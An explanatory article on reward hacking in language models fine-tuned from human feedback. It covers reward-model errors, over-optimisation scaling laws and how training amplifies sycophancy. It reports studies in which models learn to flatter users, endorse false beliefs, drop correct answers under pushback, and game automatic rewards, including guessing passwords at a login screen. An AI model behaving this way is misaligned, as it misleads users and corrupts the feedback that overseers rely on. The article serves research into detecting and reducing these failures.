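# Risks of reward hacking when a deployed language model is fine-tuned from human feedback

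## How is a deployed model trained on human feedback, and what counts as hacking the reward?

Reward hacking is a failure in machine learning in which a system scores well on its training reward while doing worse at what its designers wanted the reward to measure. It concerns chatbots and coding assistants because the companies behind them keep training them on what people approve of. This training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. It mostly works because people tend to approve of good answers, but they also approve of some bad ones, and training reinforces those just as readily.

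The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or another model imitating them, rate highly. We call anyone whose judgment affects the reward a grader. Some graders are annotators, whom the developer pays to compare answers, and others are ordinary users of the product.

### From base model to released product

Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of documents but has not yet been trained as an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Later pipelines have added much to this process but kept the steps in roughly the same order.

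OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Annotators then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect judgments because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer that the model tries out, far more than any team of people could read. So the developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

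P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the annotators' choices. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

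Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the preferences of the annotators whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. The reward models therefore matched one annotator's preferences about as well as a second annotator would, but still disagreed with any given annotator on more than a quarter of comparisons.

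In the reinforcement learning step, the model receives a prompt, writes an answer, gets a score from the reward model and changes slightly so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Training maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the supervised model's answers. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For example, if the model now gives an answer 100 times the probability that the supervised model gave it, and the developer has set the strength of the penalty at 0.1, the answer's score falls by about 0.46, which is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 100. OpenAI added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, in which harder training on an imperfect score tends to make answers worse. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on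 the comparisons, with methods such as direct preference optimisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the underlying objective is similar.

The method produced answers that annotators preferred, as intended. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

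Training continues after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in roughly a year, each with new post-training. Before releasing an update, OpenAI tests it with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Users' approval can therefore affect a model twice, once as a reward in training and again when the company decides which version to release.

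Some products run the cycle much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how the makers of the code editor Cursor update its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. The makers turn users' reactions into rewards, retrain the agent, test it and release a new version. Speed matters because feedback is most useful when it concerns the answers of the model being trained, and it becomes outdated as that model changes.

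### What each grader can see, and when

An annotator sees several answers to the same prompt side by side, usually with written instructions on what to value. This helps them notice when one answer is clearer or more complete than another. But somebody else wrote the prompt, so the annotator has to guess what that person wanted, and never learns how the advice turned out. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess might not match what the person intended. They also told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model, so the training judgments did not quite reflect what the company said it cared about most.

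Users who rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down know why they asked the question. But they typically see only one answer, may know less about the subject than the model appears to, and can rate the answer before acting on it. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because a person can be pleased with a false answer. OpenAI added these ratings as an extra reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

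Implied signals come from what people do, without anyone asking for their opinion. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, suggests a snippet of code, and the programmer either accepts it or carries on typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, so a model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

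Programmers accept an edit within moments, often before running the code. Composer's makers also track whether the edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. Those signals arrive later, generally within an hour of the edit, so they can reflect some faults that the programmer missed at first, but not faults that nobody has noticed. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will then judge a finished result.

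### Three rewards and four answers

None of these signals is quite what the developer wants. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, and determining it may take several experts with unlimited time. The human reward is what graders approve, usually working alone and in a hurry. The training reward is the automatic score used to train the model.

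The reward used in training departs from the true reward in two steps. Graders miss subtle errors and favour answers that are assertive, long or flattering, so the human reward differs from the true one. The reward model then imitates the graders imperfectly and adds errors of its own. A signal like Tab's accepted suggestions nearly eliminates this second source of error, because the user's keystroke sets the score directly, but the gap between the human reward and the true one remains.

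Wen and colleagues measured these distances for short computer programs. In their pilot study, people checking a program typically wrote two or three simple tests for it, so the training reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests available. The true reward required it to pass all the available tests, 34 on average. People's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the training reward, close to the 0.63 between one person and another, but only 0.49 with the true reward.

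An invented case shows how the three can rank the same answers. A user writes, "I borrowed £1,000 at 5% a year. If I pay nothing back for ten years I'll owe £1,500, right?" The lender adds interest once a year, so the debt will be £1,629. The user hopes to be right and does not redo the sum. The reward model has learned from many earlier judgments to associate worked tables and legal references with approval.

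| Answer | True reward | Human reward | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "No, £1,629, because interest compounds" | 1st | 3rd | 4th |
| Flattering: "Exactly, £1,500. You clearly understand money" | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| Fabricated: £1,800, citing a surcharge under a law that does not exist | 4th | 4th | 2nd |
| Subtly wrong: a neat yearly table that stops after nine years, at £1,551 | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

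The rankings depend on who is grading. An annotator with a calculator would put the correct answer first, and a reward model trained on such annotators' rankings might do the same. With the graders in the table, however, training makes the nine-year table more common than the correct answer, and the user is content with that. Training also favours the invented law over the correct answer, but this user dislikes it and may complain. Wen and colleagues consider a model that exploits only the training reward to be the less dangerous case because people who recognise a bad answer can reject it.

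### The definition, and what it leaves out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy, here the training reward, leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if one possible way of behaving scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

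Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, this proxy is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone (one point) than by cleaning the other two rooms (none), although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy still omits the kitchen, but it is not hackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise its score while leaving the owner worse off.

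Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may also choose between plans at random, with any probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving every possible behaviour the same value. Practically any reward that a company could learn from human feedback is therefore hackable, so we learn very little about a chatbot from knowing that its reward is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly argues that hackability does not settle whether the trained model performs well or badly.

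*Correlated Proxies* (2024) identifies reward hacking by comparing a trained system with a reference policy. In a traffic simulation where the reference is ordinary human driving, a controller is hacking its reward if it optimizes the proxy reward and ends up with less true reward than typical human drivers achieve. For a deployed assistant, the natural reference is the version before the latest round of training. The new version is hacking its reward if it scores higher on the training reward but answers fewer questions correctly.

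This also separates reward hacking from ordinary error. A language model can drop a year from a calculation because it is bad at arithmetic, and Ouyang and colleagues listed made-up facts among the faults of language models trained only to predict text. Showing that an error is reward hacking requires evidence that it became more frequent during training on the reward and that the reward favoured it. A wrong answer alone is not enough, even if it happens to please.

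The definition also doesn't require an intention to deceive. It compares only the scores of behaviours, so it applies regardless of what the system knows or wants. The cleaning robot in the example is just a list of rooms, yet it hacks its reward. When Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour "unintended", they mean that the developer didn't intend it, unlike in experiments where researchers deliberately prompt or train a model to mislead. A model may learn to produce persuasive wrong answers just because they earned more reward. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether some models also represent the grader and try to fool it.

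### How much human judgment remains in the reward

RLHF in 2022 relied on one reward model and a few dozen annotators. Developers now combine human ratings with other sources of feedback. One is an AI grader, a language model that scores answers in place of a person, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, a program can test the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that an AI grader passes its own blind spots on to the model being trained, and that a check on the final answer does not assess how the model reached it.

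People are still involved in training. In 2025 OpenAI said that it drew reward signals from many sources and considered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It said that the weighting of these signals was decisive for the result, but did not give the weights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to opt-outs, and that experienced professionals created data for it. The summary does not say whether the interactions serve as examples to imitate or as a source of reward.

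Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Anthropic's written standard for the model's conduct is called a constitution, and the card describes reinforcement learning with both AI graders and fixed automatic rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary when the next models came out that November. xAI and SpaceXAI give less detail about Grok. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* repeats the phrase. According to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company may also train on users' conversations with Grok, and it added anonymised data from work in Cursor when it fine-tuned Grok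 4.6.

Coding tools rely most on automatic checks. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent remove a feature from a working program, asked the model to rebuild it and used the program's own tests as the reward. Cursor reported unexpected reward hacking there too. Anthropic found that some of its automatically graded computer-use tasks had rewarded the model for guessing passwords at a login screen. Human graders are therefore one of several sources of exploitable reward. Because developers do not publish how much of the reward comes from each, an outsider who sees a fault in a finished model cannot easily tell which source produced it.

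## Why can more training on a flawed reward make a model worse?

Training on human feedback makes high-scoring answers more common, including bad answers that score highly. With enough training, these bad answers can replace good ones. Whether this happens depends on the errors in the reward and on how often the model gave such answers before training.

The training reward differs from the true reward for two reasons. The reward model makes mistakes about what graders approve, which we call the prediction gap, and graders sometimes approve false or unhelpful answers, which we call the approval gap.

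### The prediction gap: length, lists and gibberish

A reward model is trained on which answers people chose, not on their reasons. If the chosen answers were often longer, it can learn to reward length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured such biases by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then compared the models' choices between the plain and exaggerated versions with the majority choice of three people. The models' choices differed from the majority's on 39% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, reward models' choices differed more than half the time.

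Reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, when only one of two answers had list-style formatting, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, yet the trained models turned that weak tendency into a strong preference.

Developers have known for years that reward models can favour long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school maths problems with a short wrong answer and a right answer in a short and a long version. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, penalised length, which made them more likely to score a short wrong answer above a long right one.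 All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias tends to redirect optimisation towards others, because a reward model relies on several overlapping features that each carry some information about quality.

A reward model can also give high scores to unreadable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for such text in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They had a language model write replies, replaced every token (a word or piece of a word) with another according to a fixed random table, and gave the resulting nonsense to a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. They then trained the language model using the score as its reward. Training raised the nonsense's average score from −18 to 43.8, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. All 800 sampled pieces of nonsense scored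 higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The high-scoring text for a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule".

Randomly chosen tokens scored −3.4, so the reward model does not give high scores to nonsense in general. Training had to find particular patterns that the reward model scores wrongly. The experiment shows that a reward model can do very well on a benchmark of normal answers and still be very wrong about text unlike anything in its training data. It does not show that ordinary training would end in gibberish, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to find these errors, using the substitution table and no KL penalty.

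### The approval gap: what people let through

A reward model that predicted every grader perfectly would still reproduce the graders' mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly annotators hold their judgments, using a method psychologists call choice blindness. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why they chose it. They did not object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, for "specific and accurate information".

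In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the answers and the original choice enters the data, so the 91% figure is not the share of preference labels that are wrong. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The more modest lesson is that people can defend a false, fluent answer when they have no better one to compare it with, as is the case for most chatbot users.

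AI graders could also be swayed after choosing an answer. Wu told fifteen language models, without any pressure, that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of trials. When Wu instead named their real choice and urged them to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

Unreliable labels are also hard to notice afterwards. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 human comparisons and trained reward models on the result. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Noise in human judgment can therefore widen the prediction gap too, because the reward model relies more on whatever is easy to measure.

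A person can usually detect a prediction-gap exploit by reading the answer. Anyone who asked for a story and got a page of programming terms will reject it, and the developer can add that rejection to the training data. Reading the answer doesn't help with the approval gap, because the error is in the reader's own judgment. A grader who accepts a loan table that stops a year early will probably accept it again, and so will another grader with the same time and knowledge. Finding the mistake takes something they lacked, such as a calculator or the lender's final bill.

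### How training amplifies a trait

Both gaps let some bad answers score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does with them. They start from the usual goal of RLHF:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

Here β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets the model move further towards high scores. Many other papers use β for the strength of the penalty, which is 1/β in this notation, so a larger β in those papers means less pressure. A penalty strength of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10 here.

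For each prompt, the best possible solution reweights the answers that the starting model might give:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The goal equals a constant minus 1/β times the model's divergence from this reweighted distribution. A divergence is never below zero, so the goal is highest when the model matches the distribution exactly.

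Now take any trait, such as agreeing with a false belief, and let g be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. The trait's new share is the old average of g × exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share leaves a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

change in share = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

Because Z is always positive, the trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight exp(β × reward), meaning that answers with the trait have a higher average weight than answers without it. This holds whether the extra reward came from the reward model's error or from the graders' taste.

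Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time, and agreement earns one extra point of reward. With β = 1, each agreeing answer gets a weight of e, about 2.72, and each correction gets a weight of 1. Z is 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6, or about 1.69. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72, or about 0.41. Dividing the covariance by Z shows that the agreement rate rises by 24 percentage points, to about 64%. The table also shows results for stronger pressure and for a second model that starts at 1%.

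| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

If a model is confident of the facts and hardly ever endorses the false belief, moderate training increases its agreement only slightly. Shapira and colleagues trace this to a factor in the covariance, which is 0.4 × 0.6 for the less certain model and 0.01 × 0.99 for the confident one, about 24 times smaller. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where the starting model is unsure. But training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor for both models, so with enough pressure even the confident model ends up agreeing more often than not. These figures describe the ideal solution, which a training run that stops early will not reach.

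Average rewards can also be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 5. Agreement earns less on average (0.5 against 1), and light training pressure (β = 0.1) reduces its share of answers from 40% to 39%. At β = 1, its share rises to 79%, because the charming answers are weighted by exp(5), or about 148. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that the reward discourages agreement.

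### Picking the best of N answers

A developer can apply the same pressure without changing the model at all. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them and the user gets the winner. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem for this method:

change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Raising U to a high power leaves substantial weight only on the highest-scoring answers, so a larger N means more pressure.

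If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the user gets a correction only when all N answers are corrections. If 40% of the model's answers agree, the user gets an agreeing answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²) at N = 2 and 87% of the time at N = 4. For the confident model, which starts at 1%, the rate is only 4% at N = 4 but reaches 47% at N = 64. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a lead of 0.01 points does as much harm as a lead of 10 points.

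Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they measured whether a reward model scored agreeing with the user higher, on average, than correcting them. It did so on a sizeable minority of prompts. On those prompts, more optimisation (a larger N) made the selected answers agree with the user more often and so become less truthful, while on the rest it made them more truthful.

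You can't tell which of these is happening from the reward model's own scores. In Wu's experiment, reward models trained with half of their labels reversed, which makes the labels random, still gave higher scores as N rose from 1 to 64. Scores from a reward model trained on the original labels showed no improvement.

### Where the curve turns

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to carefully measure when further optimisation against a reward model starts to make a language model worse. Having people judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this large model. They then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked the large model's score, which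 served as the true reward.

The small reward model's score kept climbing. The true reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves closely followed two formulas (written here with a and b, since Gao and colleagues use β for yet another quantity):

best-of-N: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

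The number a measures the early gain, and b measures the damage that builds up. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-N is most useful at d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak.

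Further training lowers the true reward only if the reward model's errors get worse as optimisation proceeds. If the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, training would still raise the true reward, but more slowly than the score. With equal amounts of signal and noise, for instance, half of each extra point would be real. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example of an error that gets worse. Among ordinary answers, the longer one may nearly always be better, and a reward model that learns this rule will keep applying it to answers so long that nobody wants them.

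Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a sharper condition for questions with checkable answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the top-scoring right answer outscores the top-scoring wrong one, which depends on the average scores when there are few samples and on the extremes when there are many. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, and right answers score one point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly 7 samples. With a standard deviation of 1.25, it takes about 3,000. If the right answers have the wider spread, the best right answer stays ahead and more sampling keeps helping.

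Improvement followed by decline is only one of four possible curves that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists. The others are steady improvement, decline from the start, and decline followed by improvement. An imperfect reward can even be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer exactly two points too high. It still ranks the answers correctly, so the error doesn't lead to worse answers, however strongly training selects for high scores.

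Later tests have found the rise and fall in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for accuracy on school maths problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is right, so no second reward model stands in for people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. Dropping the separate reward model therefore does not remove the problem. Correcting for length did not remove it either, and may have made it worse.

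Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence the developer allows or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds roughly that logarithm, further optimisation exploits the reward model's errors and adds nothing of value. In their tests, the best achievable gain followed this pattern closely as the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. The square root of the logarithm rises by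 only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data.

Most of these curves measure only the prediction gap. When one reward model replaces the graders, its scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that over-optimisation also comes from the mismatch between people's labels and what people actually want, a mismatch their set-up could not capture.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

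In the reweighting formula, a KL penalty keeps β small but does not change the reward, so an answer that wrongly scored well still does. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward the model could reach at a given distance from its starting point.

How well the penalty works depends on the exploit. Gibberish of the kind that Zhang and colleagues found scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers on average, and a typical piece ran to about 2,000 tokens. Even if the starting model gave each of those tokens a one-in-two chance, a penalty of strength 0.1 would come to about 140 points for a model that always produced the gibberish, far more than the exploit gains. Flattery incurs a much smaller penalty because the starting model already agrees with users fairly often. In the worked example at β = 2, moving from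 40% to 83% agreement adds 0.2 points of penalty and 0.43 points of reward. The penalty is therefore strongest against bizarre exploits that any reader would catch, and weak against ordinary-looking answers that people wrongly approve.

The penalty can also fail against the prediction gap. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If errors become rare quickly enough as they get larger, loosening the penalty lets the optimal model become as good as one likes. If large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can get an enormous reward while being no more useful than the one it started from, even with the penalty in place. Large errors appeared to be rare enough to avoid this failure in the reward models they examined, but they warn that this may not be true of future sources of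 reward.

Fresh feedback reduces the prediction gap more directly. If the developer collects new comparisons on the current model's answers and retrains the reward model, people can reject any exploit that has appeared. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of training into k such rounds would raise the final true reward in proportion to log k, if a and b stay the same across rounds. Products that retrain on new user feedback every few days or hours can benefit from this. But new feedback from the same people doesn't reduce the approval gap. Users who liked a flattering wrong answer in the first round will probably like it in the next, and each round of training then makes such answers more common.

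## Why do models trained on feedback flatter and agree with users?

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts or merits support. Most people like hearing that they are right, and experiments show that a model trained on their approval can learn to tell them so. It is much less clear how much of the sycophancy in released models began this way, because many models agree too readily before anybody has rated their answers.

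### What sycophancy looks like

A sycophantic model may go along with a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an assistant John Donne's poem "Song" and attributed it to Sylvia Plath. The assistant discussed the poem as Plath's, although it named Donne when asked who wrote it.

A model may also abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly named China. They replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India.

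The other two common forms are inflated praise and validation of a bad decision. If a user shares a clumsy poem and says they wrote it, the model may call it moving and original. If a user plans to lend their savings to a friend with nothing in writing, the model may call the plan generous and trusting without mentioning the risk.

Agreeing with a user who is right is good advice, so a fair test of sycophancy has to account for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. Many other tests count only how often a model agrees with the user.

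### What graders reward

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) and found all of them sycophantic to some degree on four tasks. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. When challenged on factual questions, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

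All five models had been trained on human feedback, so comparing them could not show whether feedback was the cause. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined which answers people preferred. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the annotator chose. Its predictions were correct for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can turn a small advantage into a large change in behaviour, as the covariance formula shows.

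In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details, and reward models often favour more detailed answers. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the sycophantic reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

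The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, since each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access still generally preferred corrections with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More ratings of the same kind would not close this gap between what raters approve of and what is true.

To see how much the reward model itself contributed to sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth.

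Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether people reward agreement in general or mainly when the user is right. They used a language model to grade tens of thousands of answers from three datasets of human preferences. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries. The most common result in each dataset was a tie in agreeableness.

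In the Anthropic data, the margin was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim but only 3.4 when the user made an invalid moral one. Much of the agreement people reward is therefore deserved. But if most users in the training data were right, a reward model could still learn to favor agreement even when the user is wrong.

Replacing people with AI graders does not remove the risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that led an AI grader to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

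### When a reward model prefers agreement

In the best-of-N test described earlier, selecting from more answers made a model more sycophantic on some prompts and more truthful on the rest. To predict which would happen on each prompt, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the error scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, which Shapira and colleagues call reward tilt. This was slightly more common when the user challenged the model than when the user only suggested an answer.

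Using equal numbers of each kind of answer separates the reward model's bias from what a language model usually writes. This bias correctly predicted whether best-of-N selection would raise or lower sycophancy, even though a different model had written the answers used to measure the bias.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias toward agreement to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they take the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer and convert it into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The average across mixed pairs is the mixed-pair bias statistic. If it is positive, a reward model that fits people's preferences exactly scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones.

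A Bradley–Terry reward model turns a stronger preference into a larger difference in score, so the side that wins more comparisons can still have the lower average score. For example, a model might have one way of correcting the user and ten equally common ways of agreeing. Nine of the agreeing answers are each preferred to the correction by 55% of people, so each scores 0.20 higher than the correction. The tenth is so crude that only 1% prefer it, so it scores 4.60 lower. On average, the agreeing answers score 0.28 lower than the correction, even though nine of the ten beat it.

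As in the earlier example of the charming answer, the average poorly predicts the effect of stronger training. At β = 1, the model almost never gives the crude answer, but the nine acceptable ones become more likely relative to the correction, and the odds of agreement rise by about 10%. A few strong objections to blatant flattery therefore do little to prevent subtler flattery.

### Where in training sycophancy begins

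If human approval were the main source of sycophancy, base models would show little of it and the rate would jump when preference training began. Early results conflicted. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF hardly changed this (recounted in Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*). A later rerun of one of the tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy.

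Yao and colleagues argue that researchers had been measuring two different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from five families of open models. In some prompts, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every base model shifted its answers towards the claim, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. The ranking of speakers and wordings by influence was nearly the same in the released models.

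By contrast, when the user objected in conversation without offering a reason or another answer, the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training gave them up more often than its base model did, even after supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference training then reduced the problem in Tülu 3 and made it worse in OLMo 2. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also finds that base models generally give way much less to misleading cues.

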